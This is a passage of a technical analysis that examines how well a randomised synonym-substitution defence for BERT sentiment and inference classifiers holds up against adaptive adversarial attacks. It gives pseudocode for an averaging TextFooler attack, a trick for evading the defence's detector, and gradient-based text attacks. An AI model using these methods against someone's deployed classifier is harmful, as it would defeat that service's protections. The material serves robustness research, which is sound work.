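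Take the candidate "A charming and comical film" from the worked example in the first section. Replacing about a quarter of its five words means changing one word per copy. With invented scores, the attacker might see this:

| Randomised copy | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|
| A delightful and comical film | 0.70 |
| A charming and comical movie | 0.75 |
| A charming and amusing film | 0.90 |
| A cute and comical film | 0.58 |
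| A charming and comical picture | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.73 |

An attacker who relied on one random copy could have got any score from 0.58 to 0.90. The mean is a much better guide to how the classifier usually scores this sentence and its close variants.

The averaging fits into TextFooler as follows. BertAttack needs the same change.

```
mean_score(text):
    make k randomised copies of text
    submit each copy and record its scores
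    return the average score for each label

attack(text, correct_label):
    base = mean_score(text)[correct_label]

    for each word in text:
        importance[word] = base
            - mean_score(text without word)[correct_label]
    sort the words by importance and drop stop words

    current = text
    current_score = base
    for each word in the sorted list:
        candidates = up to 50 synonyms that pass the
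                     part-of-speech and meaning checks
        for each candidate:
            trial = current with word replaced by candidate
            result[candidate] = mean_score(trial)

        if any result ranks a wrong label first:
            return the trial closest in meaning to text
        if the lowest correct_label score < current_score:
            keep that candidate in current
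            current_score = its score

    return failure
```

(For brevity, this leaves out the bonus that TextFooler gives to words whose deletion flips the label.)

Ordinary TextFooler is the special case in which `mean_score` submits the text once, unchanged. Everything else in the search stays the same.

The cost is easy to work out, because every query becomes *k* queries. Jin and colleagues' counts for TextFooler against undefended BERT give a rough idea of the totals:

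| Collection | Ordinary attack | *k* = 5 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 166 | 830 | 8,300 |
| IMDB | 1,134 | 5,670 | 56,700 |
| MNLI (hypotheses) | 78 | 390 | 3,900 |

These totals are probably too low for a defended classifier, because more searches fail, and a failed search runs to the end of the word list. At *k* = 5, the upper limits in the first section rise to about 5,000 queries for a 20-word sentence and 54,000 for a 215-word review.

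An attacker with a private copy of the system can run this many queries quickly. At ADFAR's speed on MR sentences, 830 queries take 15 seconds and 8,300 take two and a half minutes. The number of queries matters more against someone else's server, since the owner may charge for them, limit them or look for suspicious patterns. Qin and colleagues mention defences that compare each query with earlier ones, but point out that an attacker can spread the queries over time and force the defender to keep a long, expensive history. A test can reasonably include a query limit if a real service would enforce one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that capping an attacker's computing effort without such a reason is not meaningful, because a defence that only slows each attack is no more robust.

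### How averaging repairs the word ranking

The previous section gave the chance that noise reverses the order of two words whose true importance differs by Δ, when each score has a standard deviation of σ. Averaging *k* independent scores reduces the standard deviation to σ/√*k*, so the formula becomes

P(wrong order) = Φ(−Δ√*k* / (σ√2)).

TextFooler ranks words by removing each one in turn and subtracting the shortened sentence's score from the whole sentence's score. It uses the same whole-sentence score for every word, so an error in that score shifts all the words equally and doesn't change their order.

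Suppose two words differ in importance by 0.05 and each score has a standard deviation of 0.1. With one query per score, the attack ranks them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. With five queries the figure is 21%, and with fifty it is 0.6%. The gap between the words matters a great deal:

| True difference | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 50 | *k* needed for 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 ("funny" and "charming") | 22% | 4% | below 0.1% | 5 |
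| 0.05 | 36% | 21% | 0.6% | 22 |
| 0.02 | 44% | 38% | 16% | 136 |

Five queries are enough to separate two words whose importance clearly differs, but they hardly help when the difference is small. Halving the difference quadruples the number of queries needed to separate the words equally well.

Noise also affects the choice of synonym, because TextFooler picks the lowest-scoring of up to 50 candidates. Even if all 50 were equally useless, the lowest score from a single query per candidate would be about 0.22 below the true value by chance, and the attack would make a useless substitution. Averaging *k* queries per candidate reduces this expected gap to 0.10 with *k* = 5 and 0.03 with *k* = 50. A useless substitution also wastes a position, since the search does not return to earlier words.

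All these figures are illustrative. They assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for every text. The errors are independent if the defence makes a fresh random choice for each query, as Wang and colleagues' defence does for the texts it rewrites. It is less certain that they are normally distributed. Hoang and colleagues proved that importance scores are normally distributed when a defence adds a small amount of normal noise inside the network, but synonym swaps make the score jump between separate values, and a score close to 1 has more room to fall than to rise. The normal formula becomes more accurate as *k* grows, because averages of many independent draws are close to normal even when single draws are not. The value of 0.1 for σ is also assumed, and nobody seems to have published a measured value for this defence.

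The calculation casts doubt on part of Wang and colleagues' account of their attack, which lowered accuracy by only two to seven points more than the ordinary attacks did. They argue that averaging helps little in text because it can only filter out candidates that do not survive randomisation. But they also attribute the defence's success partly to corrupted feedback, which averaging should correct, and the formula suggests that averaging over five copies corrects only part of it.

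Using *k* = 5 in text is also not comparable to using a similar number in an image attack. The image attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* took between 100 and 10,000 steps. With ten draws per step, as in the attack on stochastic activation pruning, even the shortest would use 1,000 random draws, and later steps can correct earlier errors. TextFooler with *k* = 5 ranks each word using five draws for that word and does not revise the ranking afterwards.

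An attacker could use queries more efficiently by making more copies for the ranking than for the rest of the attack. Ranking the words in a 20-word sentence takes only 21 of the 166 queries in an average MR attack, but it determines which words the other queries test. Using 50 copies for each ranking query and five for each of the others would take about 1,775 queries, roughly twice as many as *k* = 5 throughout and about a fifth as many as *k* = 50. The attacker could also start with a few copies of each text and add more only where two words' scores remained close.

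### What the published design leaves open

Wang and colleagues describe the averaging attack in only a few sentences, which could fit different versions of it. Most importantly, it is unclear whether the defence randomises the attacker's copies again. They say that the attacker sends the copies to the model under attack. That model was presumably their full system, with its detector and its own random rewriting, because their scores for the ordinary attacks in this test match those for the full system.

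In that case, each candidate goes through two rounds of substitution before it is scored. If each round replaces a random quarter of the words, one of the attacker's words has a 56% chance of surviving both (0.75²), compared with 75% for a single round. Three altered words all survive 18% of the time instead of 42%. The attacker would then underestimate how well the candidates work, because the final text will face only one round. The copies might also trigger the detector more often than the candidate itself, since they contain more odd synonyms. The attacker could therefore discard a text with a poor mean score even though the system would have passed it on unchanged.

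The copies may instead have gone to the classifier alone, without its detector and rewriter. This would avoid the double randomisation, but it would require more access than an ordinary user has, and the scores would not reflect the detector. The attacker of Qin and colleagues avoids these problems by sending the same input repeatedly, which leaves the randomising to the defence and measures exactly what a final submission would face. Making one's own copies helps mainly against a system that always rewrites a given text in the same way, because repeating the text would then reveal nothing new.

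The stopping rule is also unclear. The pseudocode above stops when the mean score gives a wrong label, but the attack could instead stop at the first copy that gets a wrong label. Suppose the true score is 0.6, so the classifier is usually right, and σ is again 0.1. One noisy score falls below 0.5 16% of the time, while a mean of five does so only 1.3% of the time. Stopping on the mean therefore produces texts that are more likely to work when submitted again. But it also removes most of the chance successes that an experimenter would record by counting errors when the search ends, so averaging could make the attack look weaker than it is by that count.

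They also report no results for other values of *k*, so we cannot tell whether the attack had reached its limit or whether accuracy would have kept falling with more copies. Testing *k* = 1, 5, 20 and 50 would have helped to settle this, and would not have needed much compute on the 20-word sentences of MR and SST-2.

Finally, the attack is not designed to avoid the detector, even though Wang and colleagues had built a way to do so for another experiment in the same study. In that experiment, attacks on plain BERT could use only texts to which the detector gave a probability of tampering below 0.5. This restriction made the attacks much less successful, but TextFooler still fooled BERT on 39.8% of the MR sentences that the model had originally labelled correctly, down from 80.4%. The defended classifier was trained differently from plain BERT, so the same texts might not fool it equally often.

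The detector also affects the averaging attack, because an attacker who stays below its threshold gets exact scores and has nothing to average. The attacker can do this without a copy of the detector by submitting each text twice and comparing the scores. If the scores differ, the system rewrote the text, and if they are identical, it almost certainly did not.

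## How much accuracy does the averaging attack take away?

Averaging over five copies lowered the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' defended system by 1.9 to 7.4 percentage points more than the ordinary attacks did. The last column of the table compares each drop with the protection claimed, which is the accuracy the defence added under the ordinary attack.

| Attack | Collection | After ordinary attack | After averaging attack | Drop (points) | Share of protection lost |
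|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | MR | 66.2% | 60.1% | 6.1 | 12% |
| | SST-2 | 72.3% | 65.8% | 6.5 | 18% |
| | IMDB | 89.2% | 87.3% | 1.9 | 2% |
| | MNLI | 68.1% | 63.4% | 4.7 | 8% |
| BertAttack | MR | 60.5% | 53.1% | 7.4 | 16% |
| | SST-2 | 65.1% | 59.3% | 5.8 | 11% |
| | IMDB | 85.4% | 82.6% | 2.8 | 4% |
| | MNLI | 66.5% | 60.2% | 6.3 | 11% |

Under the ordinary TextFooler attack on SST-2, plain BERT kept 36.2% accuracy and the defended system kept 72.3%, a gain of 36.1 points. Averaging removed 6.5 of those points, or 18%, the largest share in the eight results. The defended system did worst on MR under BertAttack, where it still labelled 53.1% of sentences correctly, compared with 13.2% for plain BERT under the ordinary attack.

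Averaging looks more effective if we count the attacker's successes. The defended system labels 92.3% of IMDB reviews correctly when nobody attacks it. Ordinary TextFooler turned 3.1% of all reviews into errors and the averaging version turned 5.0%, which is 61% more. In the other seven tests, averaging produced between 21% and 41% more successes. So for TextFooler, IMDB shows both the smallest drop in accuracy and the largest proportional gain for the attacker. Someone running a classifier should care mostly about the drop. But for judging whether averaging improves the search, the proportional gain is at least as relevant, and a third more successes from only five copies is not obviously a failure.

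### The detector's part in the result

Wang and colleagues present this experiment as a test of random synonym substitution. But all eight starting figures match their results for the full system to the decimal place, and in that system the detector selects which texts to rewrite.

The full system returns exact scores for any text that the detector passes. The detector was trained on finished adversarial examples, which usually contain several odd substitutions. To rank words, TextFooler submits texts with just one word removed, and the detector may well pass these. In that case the ordinary attack already gets an accurate ranking, and averaging has little to correct there. Averaging could even make the ranking worse, because synonym-swapped copies of each text add noise to scores that were exact. Wang and colleagues tested the detector only on original texts and finished adversarial examples,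 so how often it flags these ranking queries is unknown.

It is also possible, though less likely, that they reused the full system's figures for the ordinary attacks but ran the averaging attack against randomisation alone. On SST-2, rewriting every input had kept accuracy at 77.2% under TextFooler and 69.6% under BertAttack. The drops from those figures would be 11.4 and 10.3 points, almost twice the published differences. Testing randomisation without the detector, and measuring both columns on that same system, would have resolved the question.

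### Sampling error

Attacks on text take so many queries that experimenters usually attack a sample of the test set. Jin and colleagues used 1,000 texts from each collection, and so did Hoang and colleagues. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) also used 1,000 in most of its tests, but 500 for TextFooler on IMDB. Wang and colleagues give the sizes of their test sets, from about 1,000 sentences for MR to 25,000 reviews for IMDB, but not the number of texts they attacked. They are unlikely to have attacked every IMDB review, because at Jin and colleagues' rate of 1,134 queries per review, the averaging attack would have needed about 142 million queries.

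Suppose they drew a separate random sample of 1,000 reviews for each version of TextFooler. The standard error of the difference between 89.2% and 87.3% is then

√(0.892 × 0.108 / 1000 + 0.873 × 0.127 / 1000) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 points. The drop of 1.9 points is only 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 19% of the time. With 500 reviews per sample, the standard error would be 2.0 points, larger than the drop itself.

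The IMDB result under BertAttack is also uncertain, because its drop of 2.8 points is 1.7 standard errors with samples of 1,000. The six drops on the other datasets are between 2.2 and 3.4 standard errors, so they are harder to attribute to chance.

The IMDB drop under TextFooler looks less likely to be due to chance if both versions of the attack were run on the same 1,000 reviews. The classifier would have misclassified about 77 of these before any attack, and those errors cancel in the comparison. That leaves about 31 successes for the ordinary attack and 50 for the averaging attack. Even if the two attacks never succeeded on the same review, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and the drop would be just over two standard errors. Using the same texts is the natural way to compare the attacks, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether they did.

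Averaging seems to have an effect, since all eight results moved in the attacker's favour. If averaging made no difference and the tests were independent, that would happen once in 256 times. The tests are not fully independent, because MR and SST-2 share a pool of sentences, but the result is still hard to explain by luck. The size of the effect is less certain than these calculations suggest, because they account only for chance in which texts were chosen. An unsuitable stopping rule, or a second round of randomisation that made good candidates look bad, could have weakened the attack in all eight tests, and testing more texts would not reveal this.

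### Three explanations for the small drops

Wang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy "quite limited" and say the adaptive attacks "further prove the robustness and effectiveness of randomization". They give three reasons why averaging breaks image defences but not theirs:

1. An image attack can choose from infinitely many slightly altered pictures, while a text attack has a finite set of word combinations.
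2. Most image attacks follow gradients, which averaging can repair. Text attacks try one combination after another and have no gradient to repair.
3. Averaging can therefore only filter out sentences that stop working after randomisation, and there may be too few sentences that keep working for an attacker to find one with limited queries.

A fourth possibility is that five copies were too few. These accounts lead us to expect different things on long texts, with more copies and with more queries:

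| If the obstacle is ... | On long IMDB reviews | With more copies per candidate | With a larger query budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite set of combinations | Averaging helps more, because there are more combinations | Gains soon stop | Gains stop once the attacker has tried the useful combinations |
| The lack of gradients | Length makes no particular difference | Little gain | Little gain from averaging |
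| Too few texts that survive rewriting | Unclear: more combinations, but also more random replacements | Gains stop once the scores are accurate | Gains continue if such texts are rare, but not if there are none |
| Too few copies | Averaging helps less, if single words matter less | Accuracy keeps falling | Accuracy keeps falling if the attacker spends the queries on copies |

Wang and colleagues measured only the first of these columns. They used five copies throughout and reported neither the number of queries nor a query limit.

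#### The finite search space

A finite set of word substitutions can still produce far too many combinations to search. In a 20-word sentence with 50 substitutes for each word, there are about 142 million ways to change three words. TextFooler's greedy search tries at most 1,000 substitutions in such a sentence. Its filters reject many synonyms, but even with five usable ones per word, there are 142,500 ways to change three words, and the search stops after at most 100 substitutions.

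If the number of combinations were the main limit, averaging should also have helped more on IMDB than on MNLI, where the attacker can alter only an 11-word hypothesis. But averaging lowered accuracy more on MNLI (by 4.7 and 6.3 percentage points for the two attacks) than on IMDB (by 1.9 and 2.8). The number of successful attacks did grow by a larger proportion on IMDB for both attacks, though only barely for BertAttack (41% against 39%). This supports the explanation only weakly, because so few attacks on IMDB succeeded before averaging.

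The same finite space did not protect plain BERT, whose accuracy fell below 14% in six of the eight corresponding tests. A finite space can explain the difference only if random rewriting removes nearly all the successful combinations, and that is the third explanation.

#### The lack of gradients

There are image attacks that don't use gradients either, so we can check whether averaging helps them. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* includes such a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The defence adds random noise to each picture. One of the attacks, Square, changes square patches at random positions and keeps the changes that lower the score. Another, NES, uses the scores to estimate a gradient. Both were run against a network called ResNet50:

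| Attack | One copy, 1,000 queries | Five copies, 5,000 queries | Ten copies, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (no gradients) | 52.9% | 34.8% | 13.3% |
| NES (estimates gradients) | 92.4% | 91.3% | 90.7% |

These results are the opposite of what the second explanation implies. Averaging hardly helped NES, which estimates gradients, probably because NES already combines many noisy comparisons in each estimate. It greatly helped Square, which doesn't use gradients. The extra queries alone don't explain Square's improvement, because in a similar test it left 48.8% accuracy after 10,000 queries without averaging.

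The result shows that averaging can work without gradients, but averaging may still fail on text. Pictures differ from sentences in other ways, and an attack that can try patches thousands of times has more chances to recover from a mistake than TextFooler has.

*Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a study of image classifiers, comes closer to Wang and colleagues' view. It argues that averaging works poorly in query-based attacks because the estimated gradients remain wrong when models are highly non-linear, and because the method needs too many queries. The first reason doesn't apply to an attack that estimates no gradients. The second is a good reason to expect small gains from averaging, but only if the attacker's queries are actually limited.

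The contrast between text and images may also be less sharp than Wang and colleagues suggest. Hoang and colleagues point out that ranking words by their importance resembles estimating a gradient, but over separate words. Averaging can therefore direct the search to better words, as well as reject sentences that fail after rewriting.

#### Too few surviving sentences

The third explanation is the most plausible, but it combines two claims with different consequences. One is that no permitted change survives random rewriting, in which case the classifier is robust on that text and searching longer won't help the attacker. The other is that such changes exist but are hard to find. An attacker who searches longer will then find them, so the measured accuracy depends as much on the attacker's budget as on the defence.

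The rewriter will probably replace some of the altered words in a long IMDB review, so the attacker needs a set of changes that still works after several are lost. Accuracy may drop only slightly on IMDB because many reviews have no such set, or because a greedy search fails to find it.

Some evidence suggests that surviving sentences are not rare on SST-2. Many BertAttack examples made against plain BERT still fooled the classifier after random rewriting, although the search had not selected them for that (see the next section). Scarcity alone is therefore unlikely to explain the small drop on SST-2. These examples don't show how common such sentences are in long reviews.

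### Would more copies help?

Image researchers often use more than five copies. *Stochastic Security* (2020) puts the usual number of samples at around 10 to 30, and found that its own randomised defence needed about 150 for a sufficiently stable evaluation. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), however, reports no significant gain from averaging more than ten gradients. Both studies used white-box attacks on images, so neither gives the right number for text. But they show that the number varies between defences, so an experimenter has to find it by trying several values.

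The CIFAR-10 results also show that testing with five copies instead of ten can make a defence look more than twice as robust. Moving from five to ten copies, which doubled the total number of queries, cut accuracy under Square from 34.8% to 13.3% on ResNet50, and from 10.5% to 3.2% on a second network, VGG19.

Using more copies does not help if the total number of queries is fixed and the search becomes too short. With 1,000 queries, going from five copies to ten lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 42.0% to 35.0% but raised VGG19's from 24.2% to 30.2%. A test therefore has to vary both the number of copies and the query budget. If Wang and colleagues' software imposed a fixed query limit, their averaging attack could try only about a fifth as many candidates as the ordinary one, which would partly explain why it gained so little.

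Five copies are most likely to be too few for long reviews. When a label depends on 215 words, many of them probably have nearly equal importance. Under the assumptions of the previous section, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per score, an attacker needs about 540 copies to put two words in the right order 95% of the time if their importance differs by 0.01. The noise may well be smaller in long reviews, because the effects of many random substitutions partly cancel. If the standard deviation is 0.05, about 135 copies are enough, which is still 27 times as many as the attack used.

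The small IMDB drop could mean that almost no successful changes exist, or that the attack still could not tell which words to change. Running the attack with more copies on a few hundred reviews would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy stayed near 87% while the word ranking became stable, that would support the defence, though not conclusively, because a greedy search with perfect scores can still miss combinations. If accuracy kept falling as copies were added, the published figure would mainly reflect the choice of five copies.

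### Later tests

These results date from 2022, and Wang and colleagues ran the averaging attack only on BERT, though they also tried their detector as a constraint on attacks against RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The figures may not hold for the much larger language models that people now use to classify text. No later study appears to have repeated the averaging test against this defence on SST-2, MR, IMDB and MNLI.

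In the nearest later work, Hoang and colleagues evaluated AdvFooler, which adds noise inside the model, on IMDB and a collection of news articles. They acknowledge that they also did not test an attacker who repeats queries to estimate each word's importance, and they leave that experiment to future work. They expect such an attacker to recover, on average, roughly the same importance scores as on the undefended model. This would remove much of AdvFooler's protection, because the defence works by corrupting those scores.

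## Do other attacks lower accuracy further?

Other attacks would very probably lower accuracy further. Wang and colleagues ran several experiments that they did not present as adaptive attacks, and some of these suggest attacks that would lower accuracy more than averaging does. They also ruled out gradient-based attacks because text consists of separate words, but other researchers had already published such attacks on text.

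### Examples prepared in advance

Wang and colleagues tested random rewriting on SST-2 in two ways. To measure accuracy on fixed examples, they ran the whole attack first, then rewrote each finished sentence once before classifying it. To measure accuracy under a live attack, they rewrote every sentence that the attack submitted during its search.

With synonym substitution, fixed examples reduced accuracy to 60.4% with TextFooler and 34.5% with BertAttack. The averaging attack reduced the full system's accuracy to 65.8% and 59.3%, respectively. An attacker who ignored the defence therefore did better than one who averaged over its randomness, by about 5 points with TextFooler and 25 with BertAttack.

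The comparison is not exact, because the fixed-example test had no detector. But the detector never rejects a text. It only determines whether the rewriter runs, so the full system would rewrite every flagged example just as the test did, and would pass the missed ones to the classifier unchanged. On SST-2 it flags 89.6% of TextFooler's examples and 83.6% of BertAttack's. If rewriting rescues missed and flagged examples equally often, the full system's accuracy on fixed examples would be about

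36.2 + 0.896 × (60.4 − 36.2) ≈ 58% for TextFooler and

11.8 + 0.836 × (34.5 − 11.8) ≈ 31% for BertAttack,

where 36.2% and 11.8% are the accuracies without any rewriting. Adding the detector would therefore probably help the attacker a little. The estimates could be somewhat too low, because the full system's classifier has trained on rewritten text and might label some of the missed examples correctly.

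It also matters which classifier the attacker searched on. Wang and colleagues evidently made the fixed examples against plain BERT, because accuracy on them without rewriting exactly matches the figures for plain BERT under attack. They may have made separate examples for the classifier trained on rewritten copies, which scored 60.4% and 34.5%. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion, because they also tested the rewriter in front of plain BERT, where the attacker had searched on the same classifier without the rewriter, and accuracy was 59.6% and 35.2%.

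Few outsiders have that much access. An attacker who can only query a service has to train a substitute model, and word-swapping examples made for one model often fail on another. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested this on SST-2 with BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. TextFooler's examples succeeded 69% to 83% of the time on the model they were made for, but only 21% to 38% of the time on another. *VertAttack* (2024) reports a similar drop for BertAttack on 1,000 film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes. With no defence in place, average accuracy was 9.5% on the classifier BertAttack had queried and 66.5% on the others. An outsider with a poor substitute might therefore do no better than the averaging attack.

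The fixed-example results apply to an attacker who has the classifier's weights or a very close copy. A robustness test should include such an attacker unless the defender can justify keeping the weights secret. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of transfer attack. They suggest making the examples on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same model without the defence, and choosing examples that this model misclassifies with high confidence. TextFooler and BertAttack stop as soon as the label changes, so continuing the search could produce fixed examples that survive rewriting more often.

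### Why the live attack did worse

Here are the results for plain BERT on SST-2 with each kind of rewriting. "Fixed" and "live" refer to the two tests above.

| Rewriting | TextFooler, fixed | TextFooler, live | BertAttack, fixed | BertAttack, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | 59.6% | 74.5% | 35.2% | 68.5% |
| Adverb insertion | 54.9% | 71.0% | 43.7% | 61.0% |
| Masked-word prediction | 57.2% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 59.5% |
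| Back translation | 76.6% | 36.0% | 54.1% | 8.5% |

With synonym substitution, about 70% of the BertAttack sentences that had fooled plain BERT still fooled it after one random rewriting. Changes that survive rewriting are therefore common on SST-2, and an ordinary search on the undefended classifier finds them. The live search missed many of them, so the 68.5% accuracy measured with it overstates the classifier's robustness.

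The misspelling attack, DeepWordBug, lowered accuracy slightly more when run live. With synonym substitution, accuracy was 63.6% under the live attack and 68.5% on fixed examples. This is probably because the spelling checker corrects many of the fixed misspellings, while a live attacker can look for misspellings that it does not correct.

The advantage of live attacks over fixed examples is larger against back translation. It was the best defence against fixed examples but gave no protection against live TextFooler or BertAttack, perhaps because the attacker gets steady feedback from the translator.

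Both tests are needed because they rank the defences in opposite orders. Averaged over all four attacks, back translation came first on fixed examples (71.2%) and synonym substitution last (61.3%). Under live attack, synonym substitution came first (71.9%) and back translation last (43.8%). Masked-word prediction would have been a better choice for the full system than synonym substitution if each is judged by the lower of its two BertAttack figures (43.1% against 35.2%), though it also reduces accuracy on ordinary text more.

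Another result in the same experiments suggests that noisy feedback explains much of the gap between fixed and live attacks. Training BERT on copies with inserted adverbs should make its scores less sensitive to such adverbs, and so less noisy for an attacker. This training raised accuracy on fixed examples, from 54.9% to 55.6% for TextFooler and from 43.7% to 50.6% for BertAttack, but lowered it under live attack, from 71.0% to 52.5% and from 61.0% to 38.5%. That combination is hard to explain unless the noise had been protecting the classifier. Training on synonym-swapped copies had no such effect (74.5% became 77.2% for TextFooler). Perhaps synonyms change the meaning more than neutral adverbs do, so the scores stay noisy even after training.

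Sampling error is unlikely to explain these gaps, though the samples may have been small. All eight live results for adverb insertion, with and without the extra training, end in .0 or .5, as they would if Wang and colleagues had attacked only 200 sentences. Even if every test used only 200 sentences, the synonym-substitution gaps between fixed and live attacks would be about three standard errors for TextFooler and seven for BertAttack.

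### Getting past the detector

An attacker can also try to keep the rewriter from running by using only texts that the detector does not flag. Wang and colleagues tested attacks under that restriction against BERT and two other undefended models. Success rates fell, which they took as evidence that language models are more robust than earlier work had claimed. They acknowledged that the remaining examples "pose real potential risks", but did not test them against their own defence.

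The results for BERT can be used to estimate the full system's accuracy, using the relation between success rate and accuracy from the first section. For example, TextFooler's success rate of 39.8% on MR implies an accuracy of 86.2 × (1 − 0.398) ≈ 52%. The table compares these estimates with the results of the averaging attack.

| Collection | TextFooler, averaging | TextFooler, unflagged (estimate) | BertAttack, averaging | BertAttack, unflagged (estimate) |
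|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 60.1% | 52% | 53.1% | 73% |
| SST-2 | 65.8% | 59% | 59.3% | 82% |
| IMDB | 87.3% | 54% | 82.6% | 76% |
| MNLI | 63.4% | 46% | 60.2% | 67% |

With TextFooler, avoiding the detector appears to lower accuracy more than averaging does on all four collections. With BertAttack it appears to lower accuracy less on all but IMDB, because the detector catches most of the changes BertAttack would otherwise rely on. DeepWordBug is surprisingly effective on IMDB and MNLI, where it lowers estimated accuracy to 66% and 56%, further than either averaging attack did. The published design leaves unflagged texts unchanged, so the spelling checker presumably would not correct misspellings in them.

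The IMDB estimates matter most because the defence had looked strongest on IMDB. A 215-word review gives the attacker many words to choose from, so the attacker can skip any substitution that the detector flags. Long texts also give the rewriter the most chances to undo a change, but only if the rewriter runs.

These are only estimates because the full system's classifier, unlike plain BERT, was also trained on synonym-swapped copies, and that training may block some of the attacks. To bring accuracy back up to the level measured under the averaging attack, the training would have to block about 20% of TextFooler's successes on SST-2, 24% on MR, 49% on MNLI and 87% on IMDB. This seems possible on SST-2 and MR but very unlikely on IMDB, given that training on back-translated copies raised accuracy under live TextFooler only from 36.0% to 38.0%. Back-translation is a different kind of rewriting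 from synonym swapping, but this is one of the few results that noisy feedback probably did not distort.

The attack would also need fewer queries than averaging. Submitting each text twice and comparing the scores, as described earlier, takes about twice as many queries as an ordinary attack, while averaging over five copies takes five times as many. The one complication is the word ranking, because the detector may flag some of the texts with a word deleted. The attacker would then get noisy scores for those texts, but could average only those scores.

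Wang and colleagues propose retraining the detector on examples that escape it and repeating the process. The retrained detector would probably detect the examples that the current one misses, but an attacker might still find new ones, so each new detector would need its own test.

### Can an attacker use gradients on text?

An attacker can use gradient descent on text by making small changes to the probability of choosing a word, such as a 1% change for "funny", rather than to the word itself. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) builds an attack on this idea. Wang and colleagues cite that paper in their introduction, but not in their discussion of gradients, where they say that they "cannot use the gradient descent as optimization method since textual input is discrete".

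The attack searches for a distribution over texts instead of a single text. For each position *i* in the text and each word *j* in the vocabulary, it stores a number Θᵢⱼ, and larger numbers make that word more likely in that position. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be words or pieces of words.) The aim is to choose Θ to minimise

E[loss(z)], with the text z drawn at random from the distribution that Θ defines,

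where the loss is zero once the classifier prefers a wrong label by a set margin.

Drawing a single word at random still breaks the gradient, because a tiny change in Θ usually leaves the drawn word the same. Guo and colleagues therefore replace the draw with a weighted blend of words, using a method called the Gumbel-softmax. The weight of word *j* in position *i* is

wᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ) / T),

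where each *g* is a random number, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T controls how even the blend is. As T approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on one word. BERT begins by converting every word into a list of numbers, so it can read a blend as easily as a word. If "funny" has weight 0.7 and "comical" has 0.3, the attack feeds in 0.7 times the list for "funny" plus 0.3 times the list for "comical". The loss now changes smoothly with Θ, and the attacker can follow its gradient.

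To keep the text readable, Guo and colleagues penalise wording that a language model rates as improbable and departures from the original meaning. After 100 steps, they draw up to 100 real texts from the resulting distribution, stopping at the first one the classifier misclassifies. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB, and from 84.6% to about 10% or less on MNLI.

This attack normally needs the target model's weights, but Guo and colleagues also tested it without them. They ran the search on another model, GPT-2, and submitted up to 1,000 samples per text to BERT, seeing only the predicted label. Accuracy on IMDB fell to 8.5% after an average of 116 queries, compared with 13.6% after 1,134 for TextFooler. Drawing many candidates from one distribution seems to make up for much of the effectiveness that attacks usually lose when transferred to another model.

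Averaging over random draws also helps attacks that follow gradients on text. Hou and colleagues' attack represents both the positions to change and the replacement words as probabilities, and averages the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. On SST-2 it succeeded against plain BERT 93.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for TextFooler and 86.4% for BertAttack. With a single starting point, it succeeded 90.3% of the time with random sampling and 78.3% without. On four other datasets, including MNLI, removing the sampling lowered the success rate by 6 to 15 points. BERT had no random defence in these tests, so the draws came from the attack itself, but EOT uses the same kind of average.

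An attacker could extend this to random synonym substitution by averaging over rewritings as well:

E[loss(t(z))], with both the text z and the rewriting t drawn at random.

Synonym substitution fits this framework quite naturally. Suppose the rewriter picks a position where word *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and replaces word *j* with synonym *v* with probability *S*ⱼᵥ. The weight of *v* after rewriting is then

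Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*S*ⱼᵥ,

which is a simple weighted sum, so the gradient passes through it. In practice the attacker would have to approximate, because BERT splits some words into several pieces and a synonym may have a different number of pieces from the original.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a general way round such obstacles. If a preprocessing step g returns something close to its input, an attacker can run g exactly when computing the output, but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

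∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the search needs more steps, but it usually points in a useful direction. Combined with EOT, this technique defeated image defences that were random and non-differentiable. The approximation might work less well on text because synonyms are further apart than similar pixels.

These results do not prove that a gradient attack would break random synonym substitution, because neither group tested that defence. Hou and colleagues attacked six classifiers hardened by special training, and Guo and colleagues attacked undefended ones. Hoang and colleagues came closer by testing several randomised defences. They gave HotFlip, an older gradient attack, the original parameters of an undefended model, then ran each finished example through the defences five times and took the majority label. They acknowledge that the attack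 was not designed to use the defence's noise distribution. HotFlip is also a weak attack, since it succeeded on only 56% of SST-2 sentences against undefended BERT in Hou and colleagues' tests.

High success rates for gradient attacks also overstate the danger when the changes alter the meaning. In one of Guo and colleagues' MNLI examples, "no assigned value" became "varying assigned value", which arguably changes the correct answer. Hou and colleagues asked four people to label SST-2 sentences that both their attack and a competing one, BAE-R, had altered successfully. The people's labels matched the original label for only 43.5% of the sentences from Hou and colleagues' attack and 39.75% of those from BAE-R. With two possible labels, guessing would score about 50%, so many of the altered sentences had probably changed sentiment. Results from a gradient attack on the randomised defence would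 be weak evidence without stricter checks on meaning.

Wang and colleagues let their attacker use only the model's scores, and their results may hold for such an attacker even if gradient attacks succeed. But they explained the small effect of averaging by saying that text attacks have no gradients for averaging to correct, which is true of TextFooler and BertAttack but not of all text attacks.

### Warning signs from image defences

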